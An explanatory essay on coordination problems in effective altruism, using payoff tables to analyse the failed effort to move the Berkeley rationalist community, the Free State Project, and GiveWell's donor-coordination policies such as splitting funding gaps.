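# Coordination in effective altruism: why collective action on AI is harder than on moving city or giving money

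## Effective altruism and four kinds of coordination problem

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. The name dates from 2012, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. Staff of Giving What We Can, which promotes giving to effective charities, and of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, coined it when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement has tens of thousands of followers in more than 70 countries, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on its website. Its followers are motivated by the idea that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigned against factory farming, prepared for pandemics and, increasingly, worked on the dangers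 of artificial intelligence.

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The movement grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency platform FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's public face and was later convicted of fraud.

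### Who holds the money

Money is far more concentrated than membership. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) counted more than 70 organisations that direct donations to effective charities, and estimated that two of them, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, move about 80 per cent of the money.

GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, researches which health and poverty programmes achieve the most per dollar. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving began as Open Philanthropy, a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. It became independent in 2017 and took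 its present name in November 2025. It finds and recommends grants, chiefly for Good Ventures. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

The boards also overlap. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's (GiveWell, 2017). In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

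The movement's interest in AI came from people worried about the far future. According to doc.surf's *Effective altruism*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, they came together with the charity evaluators and career advisers in the late 2000s. Their institutions included the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. People from the movement later helped start safety teams at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Both are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level.

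Anthropic's ties are the closest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in the movement's early days but has since distanced himself from it. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Karnofsky, who now works there too. When the company went public in November 2026, Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz was an early investor. The company's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

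Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement has become a way of distributing money among its own researchers and activists. By its count, nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety. Berger gives a higher total for the grants, so the share is approximate, but it is fairly close to Moore's estimate of about half. Whether or not the criticism is fair, people this closely connected should find it easy to agree on a plan.

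People who share a goal often fail to coordinate on who should do what, and the reason need not be selfishness. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* blames "single-player thinking", in which each person looks for the best thing to do while assuming that everyone else's actions stay fixed. Suppose a research institute is short of $100,000. A donor who fills the gap may believe they caused all the resulting research, even though another donor would probably have filled it. A donor who holds back because someone else will probably give may also be wrong, since their gift would have freed the other donor's money for something else.

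### Four games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It classifies these situations by their payoffs. In the tables below, two people, Ana and Ben, choose at the same time. Each cell gives Ana's payoff and then Ben's, and higher numbers are better. An outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, when neither could do better by changing only their own choice (W. W. Norton, *A Primer on Game Theory*).

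The mildest case is pure coordination, where both parties want the same thing and only have to coordinate their actions. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives an example. Two donors have $10,000 each and like the same two charities, neither of which can make good use of more than $10,000 this year. Both donors have the same payoff, which is the total amount well spent, in thousands of dollars.

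| Pure coordination | Ben gives to charity A | Ben gives to charity B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives to charity A** | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| **Ana gives to charity B** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 |

Both outcomes in which they choose different charities are stable. If each picks at random, they choose the same charity half the time and waste $5,000 on average. They can avoid this by sharing their plans. Once Ana says she is giving to charity A, Ben has every reason to believe her and choose B.

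An assurance game adds risk. Suppose Ana and Ben could found a charity that needs both of them, but each would have to leave a good job to do it.

| Assurance game | Ben leaves his job | Ben keeps his job |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana leaves her job** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana keeps her job** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two outcomes are stable again, but one is better for both. The older name for the game is the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. Rational players may choose the hare even if they are not averse to risk. Brilliant's *Game Theory* is therefore wrong to say that perfectly rational players will settle on the stag and that only risk aversion stops them. If Ana thinks the chance that Ben will leave his job is *p*, leaving hers is worth 4*p* to her on average and keeping it is worth 3, so she should leave only if *p* is above three quarters. At 70 per cent,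 she should stay even if she does not mind risk.

A promise helps here because Ana will want to keep it if Ben believes it. She also has no motive to mislead him, since she gains nothing from his leaving if she plans to keep her job. She would have a motive if Ben's departure opened up a promotion for her, making it worth 3.5 to stay behind alone. She would then want him to resign whether or not she planned to follow, so her promise would be weaker evidence of her plans. A pledge that takes effect only when both have signed removes the danger of resigning alone.

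In the two remaining games, somebody has to pay for a shared benefit. Imagine a study that would be worth 5 to Ana and 5 to Ben. The study is a public good, which means that everyone can benefit from it whether or not they paid. Someone who benefits but leaves others to pay is free riding. Say the study costs 4, and Ana and Ben split the cost equally if both are willing to pay.

| Game of chicken | Ben pays | Ben does not pay |
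|---|---|---|
| **Ana pays** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Ana does not pay** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In this game of chicken, each wants the other to pay but would rather pay than leave the study unfunded. The stable outcomes are the two in which only one pays, and each prefers the one in which the other does. If both choose at random, with the odds that make paying and not paying equally attractive, each pays one time in three and the study goes unfunded four times in nine. Talking helps less than it did before, because each would like to be first to announce that they are not paying. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) analyses two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for one, and shows that non-binding talk can bring partial but never complete coordination when there is even a small conflict of interest. A rule for taking turns works better. Over two such studies, Ana and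 Ben would average 3 each, as much as if they had shared the cost of both. Whoever's turn it is has reason to pay, because they get 1 if they do and 0 if the study goes unfunded.

Now let the cost of the study rise from 4 to 6 and leave everything else as it was.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben pays | Ben does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana pays** | 2, 2 | −1, 5 |
| **Ana does not pay** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

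Ana does better by not paying, whether Ben pays (5 against 2) or not (0 against −1). The same holds for Ben, so both defect, meaning that each puts their own gain ahead of the joint plan. Each ends up with 0, when they could have had 2 each if both had paid. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners, each of whom gains by confessing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. Mutual defection is the only stable outcome, and the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). Telling Ana more about Ben's intentions therefore wouldn't change her best choice.

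A penalty does change the outcome. Ana can gain at most 3 by defecting, so any fine above 3 makes paying her best choice whatever Ben does. Governments can impose fines, and courts can enforce contracts. A community that can do neither can still exclude members who defect, as 80,000 Hours notes.

Caring about the other person also changes the payoffs, but partial concern can still leave a conflict. If Ana valued Ben's gains as much as her own, she would look at the sum in each cell, which is 4 whenever somebody pays and 0 when nobody does. If Ben did the same, the dilemma would disappear, and they would only need to make sure that one of them paid. This reasoning underlies 80,000 Hours' suggestion that communities with shared aims should resist such failures best, which it offers as speculation on a question that has had little research. But suppose Ana and Ben each give the other's gains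 half the weight of their own. Free riding while the other pays is then worth 4.5, sharing the cost 3, paying alone 1.5, and leaving the study unfunded 0, which makes it a game of chicken again. Donors who agree on most things but rank their favourite causes differently are in roughly that position.

### What talking can do

These distinctions matter because talking is the easiest remedy and the one people try first. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define the term as talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoffs, and ask when a listener should believe it. Their example is a job applicant whose employer has one demanding post and one undemanding post. If she would be happier in the post that suits her ability, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding post regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either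 way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. They conclude that cheap talk often matters but does not generally bring about the best result.

Pure coordination is like the honest applicant's case, and an assurance game often comes close. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues (1992) let players send each other non-binding messages. In one type of game, players reached the outcome that was better for both more often when one player could send a message to the other. Some failures persist, and the review of such experiments in *Coordination with Communication under Oath* attributes them to the lack of any penalty for breaking one's word.

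In a prisoner's dilemma played once, talk fails for two reasons. Ana wants Ben to pay whether or not she intends to pay, so he learns nothing from her promise. Even if he believed it, he would do better to keep his money. Farrell and Rabin add that real people lie less than theory predicts. Someone who hates to break a promise may well keep one, but for that person breaking it carries a penalty that isn't in the original game.

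Public goods can take either form, as the study that cost first 4 and then 6 shows. People are tempted to free ride in both, but in a game of chicken somebody still has a reason to pay. The more people a good benefits, the wider the gap between its total value and its value to any one payer. If a hundred people each valued the study at 5, it would be worth 500 in all, but at a cost of 6 none of them would gain by funding it alone. In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) applied this reasoning to early-stage research, where the returns spread so widely that almost nobody has a strong profit motive to pay. It described AI safety similarly, saying that a company is rewarded at once for advancing its models, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne by others.

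### Three senses of "harder"

Effective altruists have faced three such problems on a larger scale: whether to move together from the area around Berkeley, California, to somewhere cheaper, who should fund a charity that several donors favour, and how fast and how carefully companies should build AI. At first sight, the move is an assurance game, the shared charity a game of chicken and the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. These labels are provisional, since a modest change in costs was enough to turn one game into another. For example, an AI company that would gladly slow down if it were sure its rivals would too is in an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma.

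Coordinating on AI has a reputation for being harder than coordinating on moving city or giving money, but "harder" can mean several things. It may mean that the incentives are worse, so that people gain by defecting even when everyone else keeps to the plan. It may mean that people have had less success so far, which looks doubtful because the attempts to move city largely failed, while rival AI companies have taken some joint steps. Or it may mean that the stakes are higher. They surely are, but multiplying every number in a payoff table by a thousand doesn't change which outcomes are stable. Given what the people involved stand to gain and lose, which game is each of these problems, and in which of these senses, if any, is AI harder?

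## Moving to a new city together

Many effective altruists around Berkeley also belong to the rationalist community, a network of people who want to reason better and mostly know one another through the website LessWrong. Outsiders had been telling the Berkeley rationalists to leave almost since the first of them settled there. Rents were very high, and residents complained about wildfires, blackouts and crime. Hundreds stayed anyway, largely because the other rationalists were there.

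### Why a bad location can last

A hub becomes more useful as more people join it. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a LessWrong post from November 2020 by an employee of MIRI, describes how this worked in Berkeley. The employee and a friend had each worked for four different rationalist or effective altruist organisations, which was possible only because so many were close together. People also found friends, partners and co-founders there. Any city with the same people would have offered the same benefits, whatever its housing or climate.

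Newcomers then choose the hub because they expect other newcomers to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point. In his best-known example, two people have to meet in New York but haven't agreed where, and many choose Grand Central Station. It need not be the best place to meet, as long as each person expects the other to go there.

Suppose 100 people live in a hub and would all prefer to be together somewhere else. Moving lowers a person's payoff by 10, and each other person who moves raises it by 0.25. Staying has a payoff of 0. Someone who moves with *n* others therefore gains 0.25*n* − 10.

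| Others who move | Gain to each mover |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 |
| 20 | −5 |
| 40 | 0 |
| 49 | 2.25 |
| 99 | 14.75 |

A move pays only if more than 40 others go. This is an assurance game with 100 players, and they could remain in the worse city indefinitely, although each would gain 14.75 if they all left. (The example ignores the fact that every departure makes the old hub worse, which would lower the number needed.)

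Real people differ in how many others must move before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there.

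Let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is *r* or less. If a share *r* has joined so far, *F*(*r*) will have joined at the next step, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the moving example everyone has a threshold of 41, so if nobody has joined at the start, nobody ever will.

Granovetter listed migration among the applications of his model, which he thought was especially useful for cases where most people favour an action but it doesn't happen. He also warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does, so the rationalists' decision to stay in Berkeley is weak evidence that they liked it. But cascades may be less fragile than his example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone who moves for a private reason, such as a new job,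 could fill a gap that would otherwise have stopped the cascade.

### How a contract removes the doubt

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if a stated number of others also pledge. In the moving example, that number could be 50. If only 30 people sign, nobody has to move, so nobody loses anything. If 50 sign, each will have at least 49 companions and gain at least 2.25. The other 50 then have good reason to follow, since anyone who joins 50 movers gains 2.5. Once all 100 have moved, each gains 14.75. A target of 42 would be just enough in theory, but with 50, nine signers could drop out without leaving the others worse off for moving.

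*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates a weakness of the contract with a story about a flood. A town needs a dike six feet high, and a lower one would be useless. A resident who works on it while the others stay at home loses 100. If the others build it, the resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. A resident might therefore stay at home because they doubt the others will help, or because they want to free ride. The mayor can remove the doubt by promising that work will start only if enough people turn up, but to remove the temptation to free ride as well, he has to make the work conditional on everyone in town agreeing.

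Even then, residents may not bother to sign. If signing takes a little effort and each resident expects the others not to sign, nobody does, as they all expected. Tabarrok proposed that if the contract fails, the organiser should pay everyone who signed. He called this a dominant assurance contract, because when everyone's signature is needed, signing becomes the best choice whatever the others do. If the contract succeeds, the organiser can charge the signers a fee, so a business might offer such contracts for profit.

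In the moving example, suppose signing takes effort worth 0.1 and the organiser promises each signer 0.5 if fewer than 50 sign. Someone who expects the contract to fail now gains 0.4 by signing. If enough people reason this way, the contract succeeds and the organiser pays nothing. At worst, 49 people sign and the organiser owes 24.5. Free riding hardly arises, because nobody can enjoy living in the new hub without moving there. People who let others sign first and then follow them would save at most the 0.1 of effort.

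In an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas, dominant assurance contracts increased the provision of public goods, according to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). The contracts work less well when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the result. Tabarrok considered a large group whose valuations were private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and found that the most profitable contract succeeded only about half the time. A 2023 LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, doubts that they could raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. Someone organising a move would have the same difficulty, since people who like the idea may put very different values on leaving their homes.

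Rationalists knew about these ideas. *The Rationalist Move Club*, a post by someone who lived outside the Bay Area, proposed that people interested in moving should each put $500 into a fund. If the club failed to reach a set size, perhaps 20 members, everyone would get their money back. Otherwise, members would plan for about a year and then vote. Anyone who voted to go ahead with a city would deposit another $2,000, to be returned once they had a home there or after three years, whichever came first. Members who changed their minds would eventually get everything back, so the deposits would have shown who was serious but barely punished anyone for staying behind.

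### The debate about leaving Berkeley

The MIRI employee had started the debate in September 2020 with *The rationalist community's location problem*. According to the post, people had always told the Berkeley rationalists to move to some "Location X", but nobody agreed on where it was. The candidates included New York, Oxford, Prague, Blackpool, a castle, a private island and "wherever the speaker is from". The employee had previously dismissed them all because hundreds of people with jobs, leases and friends in Berkeley would have had to leave together.

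The pandemic seemed to change this. Work and school had gone online, people could end expensive leases, and they couldn't see their friends anyway. Most of the shared houses the employee knew of had moved or dissolved. In terms of the example, people now lost less by moving. If the loss fell from 10 to 4, each person would need 17 companions instead of 41.

Commenters named many favourite cities and had many different requirements. By November the employee had built a spreadsheet to compare the options, but its nearly 1,500 cells were too many for one person to fill in. Even a complete version would not have settled where to move, since people first had to decide what they valued. Some wanted cheap housing and others high salaries, which seldom go together. People also disagreed about whether avoiding winter was worth putting up with wildfires.

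The November post also estimated that the community had 400 or more people. The employee counted about 30 shared houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, assumed five people lived in each, and guessed that about half the community lived in such houses. That gives 380, which the employee thought was probably low because nearly 300 people had bought tickets to the community's winter solstice event in 2019.

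MIRI was then considering rural New Hampshire and the Toronto area. The employee and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. Friends, partners and jobs would be hard to find there, and anyone who fell out with MIRI would have no one else nearby to turn to. The people most willing to go would probably be older and married, and their departure would split the community.

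The employee advised everyone, including MIRI, to stay in the Bay Area, or to choose Boston if they had to leave California and Oxford if they had to leave the United States. The employee disliked living in Berkeley more than most did, and would probably have moved the whole community to Oxford if a magic wand could have done it, but thought the risk of losing the existing community outweighed that preference. Someone in an assurance game reasons this way after concluding that too few others will move.

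Other people thought the Bay Area was better for their work, even if it was unpleasant to live in. One commenter on the September post argued that organisations could recruit programmers and meet professors more easily there than anywhere else. If that was right, staying was not entirely a failure of coordination, because a successful move would have left some of the community worse off. The same commenter proposed a vote on a location followed by an assurance contract, perhaps with 50 signatures, but admitted they were probably too attached to a shared house to take part.

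### What MIRI decided, and where else people went

In May 2021 MIRI announced that it was moving "with high probability". According to *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, its staff had spent hundreds of hours looking for a quiet campus within reach of a city. They had narrowed their search to 30 promising areas of the United States and found suitable properties near Bellingham, in Washington state, and Peekskill, north of New York City. MIRI thought it was as likely to end up in ordinary offices in a city such as Reno, Nevada, as on a campus in or near Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar.

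Seven weeks later MIRI decided to stay unless a new reason to move arose. Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, said the main reason was that MIRI had become less sure of its research strategy. It didn't want to pay a large upfront cost for a site that might not suit it in two or five years. It also planned to let more staff work away from Berkeley. The two towns also looked worse than before. Bellingham seemed isolated and dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

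MIRI was a single employer, so it could have moved without first persuading hundreds of independent people. It still stayed, mainly because it was unsure what it would need in future, and an assurance contract would not have resolved that uncertainty.

Moving to smaller hubs elsewhere took less commitment. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, an English seaside town, opened in 2018 and offered free or cheap board to people working on effective altruist projects. A guest could benefit even if few others came, so the threshold for going was close to zero. The Prague hub grew gradually. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning skills, ran several workshops a year there and trained a group of Czech instructors. Europeans could also move to Prague far more easily than to California.

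Hubs that relied on one institution were fragile. FTX paid for effective altruists to come and work in the Bahamas, where it had its headquarters, until the company collapsed in November 2022. The November 2020 post had recommended Oxford partly because the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, was there, but the institute closed in 2024.

### The Free State Project

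The commenter who proposed a contract with 50 signatures cited as a precedent 20,000 libertarians who, in the commenter's account, voted on a place to live, agreed to go once 20,000 had signed, reached that number "and moved". The account is roughly right about the vote, the agreement and the signatures, though not about their order, but it is wrong about the move.

Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student at Yale, proposed the Free State Project in 2001. He wanted 20,000 libertarians to move to one state with a small population so that they could influence its politics. NHPR's *You Asked, We Answered* reproduces the original pledge, in which signers declared their "solemn intent" to move within five years of the 20,000th signature. The pledge left the state's name blank, and signers were already arguing about which state to choose. One threatened to leave the group if it chose New Hampshire,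 and another wanted somewhere warm.

Members of the Free State Project chose a state by vote in 2003, when about 5,000 people had signed up. The project's *Our History* records that they used the Condorcet method, which looks for the option that would beat each of the others in a two-way contest. New Hampshire won and Wyoming came second among the ten states on the ballot, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Libertarian Group Targets New Hampshire* (2003). The Sun Journal reported that New Hampshire came first among voters from every region except the West. After the vote, later recruits knew which state they were considering, and people who disliked the choice could stay out.

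The organisers hoped to collect 20,000 signatures on the pledge by 2005 or 2006, but had only 10,000 in early 2010, as Reason's *The Free State Project Gets Halfway There* reported. They reached the target in February 2016, more than 12 years after the vote. By then the pledge was also weaker. In 2014, with more than 4,300 signatures still to find, Sorens wrote that the pledge was not a promise. Miscellany Blue's *Jason Sorens lowers the bar* quotes his new guideline that people should sign if they thought they had a better than even chance of being able to move within seven years. They wouldn't have to live in New Hampshire full time.

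In September 2017, 19 months after sign-ups reached the target that triggered the move, Sorens told InsideSources that 2,000 people had moved, which would be 10 per cent of the signers if all of the movers had signed. He didn't expect everyone on the list to come. A few months later NHPR reported about 4,300 Free Staters in the state, but as many as 3,000 of them might be natives who had joined without moving. The number of movers is therefore uncertain and could have been as low as about 1,300. On an old sign-up page, the Free State Project claims more than 4,900 participants "already in New Hampshire", but it also welcomes people who have always lived there.

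Later estimates are higher. In April 2025 the project's director told InDepthNH that between 3,000 and 7,000 current residents had moved there because of the project. By March 2026 the organisation estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved over 25 years, according to the Concord Monitor. These figures include everyone who came with the project, whether or not they had signed by 2016. Even if all of them had signed, the highest estimate would be half of the 20,000.

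Many of those who moved hadn't waited for the contract. By 2008 an earlier campaign, called "First 1000", had attracted 1,000 signers and more than 400 movers. A Free Stater won a seat in the state legislature in 2006, ten years before the project had its 20,000 signatures. These people had low thresholds, in Granovetter's sense: they needed few others to move before they would. Those who would move only with 20,000 others were relying on signatures that took almost no effort to give, and most of the signers never moved.

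A few thousand people, with local allies, were enough for the Free State Project to gain influence in New Hampshire, so its target of 20,000 was probably much higher than it needed to be. Jason Osborne, who moved from Ohio in 2010, is majority leader of the state's House of Representatives. The Nation (2026) reported that a libertarian group gave 166 of the 400 representatives a score of 85 per cent or more for their voting, though many of them are not Free Staters.

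The libertarians also had less to lose by moving than the rationalists did. They lived all over the country, so those who moved gave up a home and perhaps a job, but seldom a community of libertarians. The Berkeley rationalists would have had to give up an existing hub for one that might never form.

### Whether others will come, and where to go

Leaving Berkeley was hard because people doubted that enough others would come and disagreed about where to go. A contract can remove the doubt but not the disagreement.

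Suppose all 100 people in the example want to leave, but 40 will sign only for Boston, 35 only for Oxford and 25 only for Austin. If each city has its own contract requiring 50 signatures, all three will fail. A vote whose result everyone accepts would solve the problem if living in a second-choice city reduces a person's gain by 3. If Boston won, its supporters would gain 14.75 each and the others 11.75, so everyone would be much better off than if they stayed.

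A vote can't help people who would be worse off moving no matter who else came. For someone who cannot get a visa, or whose partner cannot find work in the new city, the burden of moving may be 30 instead of 3. If 30 of the 100 are in this position, the other 70 can still go and gain 7.25 each, but the 30 lose most of their friends. Many such cases came up in the Berkeley debate, and if only some people had moved, they would have broken up the community they were trying to preserve.

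Bad incentives explain little of this failure. Hardly anyone gains by secretly breaking a plan to move, and everyone can see who has arrived. A signer who stays behind while the other 49 go gives up 2.25, and the 49 lose only that signer's company. Most of the Free State signers who stayed home had probably just found that moving would leave them worse off, and staying did not exploit those who moved.

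People who move too early can also go back, although they will have paid for two moves and the hub may have changed while they were away. The MIRI employee worried that the Berkeley community might break up before another had formed, leaving no community to return to.

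## Deciding who funds a charity that several donors favour

Donors can change their plans much more easily than people can move to another city, because they have no leases to break or friends to leave behind. A gift can also do some good even if nobody else gives. In the Berkeley case, people thinking of moving worry that too few others will come, whereas a donor may hope that others will pay instead.

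### The giver's dilemma

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $100,000 to give away this year. They share a favourite charity, which can use exactly $100,000, but have different second choices. Each values $100,000 for the favourite at 10, $100,000 for their own second choice at 6, and any amount for the other's second choice at 0. If both are willing to fund the favourite, each gives it $50,000 and gives the remaining $50,000 to their own second choice.

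| Giver's dilemma | Ben funds the favourite | Ben funds his second choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana funds the favourite** | 13, 13 | 10, 16 |
| **Ana funds her second choice** | 16, 10 | 6, 6 |

This is a game of chicken, since each wants the other to pay for the favourite but would rather pay than see it get nothing. If Ana learns that Ben will pay, she will fund her second choice instead, and Ben would do the same, so each has a reason to hide their plans. Both may wait, conclude that the other will pay, and fund their second choices. The entry on philanthropic coordination on the website Effective Altruism Concepts warns of this outcome. If they choose at random, with the odds that make the two options equally attractive, the favourite gets nothing about 18 per cent of the time.

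In 2014, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* named the problem and proposed that Ana and Ben tell each other their plans and pay half each. Splitting the cost does no more good in total than letting Ben pay alone, since their payoffs add up to 26 either way. But if both expect to split it, neither gains by keeping quiet.

GiveWell faced the dilemma itself that year. A donor told it they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought the charity should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor wanted it to get nearer $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted fully on this information, it would have steered $1 million less to the charity from other people, and the donor's gift would not have raised the charity's total. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, the charity would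 have ended up with $7.3 million. They agreed on $6.8 million, halfway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million. In *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II*, GiveWell then offered similar terms to anyone who disagreed with its targets and reported a gift.

### Funging, matching and splitting

GiveWell could bargain with one donor but not with thousands. *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (GiveWell, 2015) compared three policies that a large donor could adopt towards small ones. If a charity needs $10 million and small donors give it $4 million, it still needs $6 million.

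With funging, the large donor waits to see what the small donors give and then fills the rest of the gap. With matching, it gives a dollar for every dollar they give. With splitting, it commits in advance to giving a fixed share of the gap, here half, regardless of what they do.

| Policy | Large donor gives | Charity receives | Effect of an extra $1,000 from a small donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | $6 million | $10 million | $0 |
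| Matching | $4 million | $8 million | $2,000 |
| Splitting | $5 million | $9 million | $1,000 |

Only funging fills the gap, but it leaves small donors with no reason to give to that charity, because their gifts only save the large donor money. Matching rewards small donors for giving but lets them decide how much the large donor spends. If small donors gave $1 million, the charity would be $8 million short, and if they gave $7 million, it would receive $4 million more than it could use. Splitting doesn't change small donors' incentives, but it may leave part of the gap unfilled.

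GiveWell consulted the economist Nageeb Ali about the choice (*A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*, 2016). He had not seen splitting before but thought it defensible. Under splitting, the large donor moves first, and everyone else can see how much remains for them to raise. Ali thought small donors might take a couple of years to notice that a large donor was offsetting their gifts by giving less itself, but would eventually respond, as players do in contribution experiments.

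Ali and Karnofsky also discussed a compromise, in which the large donor pays half at first, waits, and then pays half of whatever is left. In the example, the large donor would add $500,000 to its $5 million, and the charity would receive $9.5 million in total. An extra $1,000 from a small donor would then raise the charity's total by $500.

### The 50 per cent rule

For 2015, GiveWell advised Good Ventures to split charities' funding gaps with individual donors, except for the most valuable gaps, which it wanted Good Ventures to fill completely. Those came to $24.9 million. GiveWell then added up all the gaps that looked clearly better than giving cash to very poor people and that suited individual donors, and halved the total. It advised Good Ventures to give the larger of the two sums, which was the halved total of about $44.4 million.

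GiveWell chose 50 per cent largely because it did not want to base the figure on a forecast of what individuals would give. With a forecast, the more individuals were expected to give, the less Good Ventures would have given, which is funging again. GiveWell also worried that if Good Ventures filled every gap, it would have to stop recommending those charities to individuals, who were likely to give them tens of millions of dollars that year and perhaps far more later.

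Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, thought this needlessly adversarial. Small donors hadn't started to hold back, so he saw no reason for Good Ventures to do so. He added in *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 3* that the case for splitting depended on very pessimistic assumptions about effective altruists' ability to cooperate, which nobody seemed to have tested seriously. Karnofsky replied that splitting was an attempt to reach the result that an open discussion with individual donors would have produced, had one been possible. Ali's point about delayed reactions also supports GiveWell, because donors' not having held back yet was weak evidence that they never would.

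Hoffman also thought that Good Ventures was so much larger than GiveWell's other donors that its fair share was probably above 80 per cent. Karnofsky answered that individual giving would grow, and that 50 per cent was within the range of what might be fair in the long run. He was right about the growth. Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy, supplied about half of the money GiveWell raised from 2012 to 2020, according to GiveWell (2021). In 2024 GiveWell raised $415 million, of which about a quarter came from Good Ventures and its advisers and $307 million came from other donors. But if a fair share depends on what each donor can afford, these figures don't show what Good Ventures' share should be.

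Hoffman's last objection was that partial funding misled people. Small donors could infer that Good Ventures considered these charities among its best options and that there wasn't enough money to fund them fully. He thought it highly unlikely that both were true. GiveWell had published its reasons, but someone who looked only at its list of charities would not have seen them.

### Gaps that return the following year

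Splitting protects a small donor's influence for one year, but if the unfilled gap carries over, the large donor may still offset most of the gift in later years. Suppose a large donor pays half of the remaining gap every year, and a small donor gives $100 after the first payment. The following year's gap is $100 smaller than it would have been, so the large donor gives $50 less. A year later it gives $25 less, and a year after that $12.50 less. By then the large donor has given $87.50 less in total, so the small donor's $100 has added only $12.50 to the charity's funds.

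The effect is weaker if some needs disappear before anyone meets them. If a share *d* of the unfilled gap lapses each year, for example because a bed net distribution never takes place, the lasting effect of a gift is 2*d*/(1 + *d*) of its face value.

| Share of the unfilled gap that lapses each year | Lasting effect of $100 |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $18.18 |
| 25 per cent | $40.00 |
| 50 per cent | $66.67 |

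A large donor could avoid this by paying half of each year's new needs and ignoring the old ones, though it might then leave valuable work unfunded. GiveWell acknowledged in 2014 that gifts would partly cancel out over the years, but considered the link indirect and rough. A charity's needs and GiveWell's forecasts change a lot from year to year, so real funders adjust less exactly than the halving in the example suggests.

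### What replaced the rule

The 50 per cent rule lasted only a year. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now thought, very tentatively, that money saved for later would do more good than money given to GiveWell's top charities. He still recommended giving them $50 million, partly because a sudden cut would disrupt other people's plans. He also still favoured splitting in the hardest cases, but thought he had spent too much of the year on coordination and too little on what the money could achieve later.

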